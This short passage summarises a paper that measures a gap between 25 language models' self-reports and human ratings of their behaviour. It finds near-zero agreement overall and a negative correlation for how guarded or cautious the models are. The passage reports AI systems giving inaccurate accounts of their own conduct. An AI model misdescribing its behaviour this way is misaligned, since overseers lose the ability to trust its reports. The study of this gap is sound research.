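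Comparing models with one another controls for knowledge they all share, because that knowledge can't explain why one model rates itself as more cautious than another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* makes this comparison and reports an average correlation of 0.09 between models' self-reports and human ratings of their behaviour, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The gap was clearest for guardedness, or how cautious a model is. Human raters and a separate set of automated ratings largely agreed about which models were more guarded, with a correlation of 0.63, but the models' self-reports had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings.
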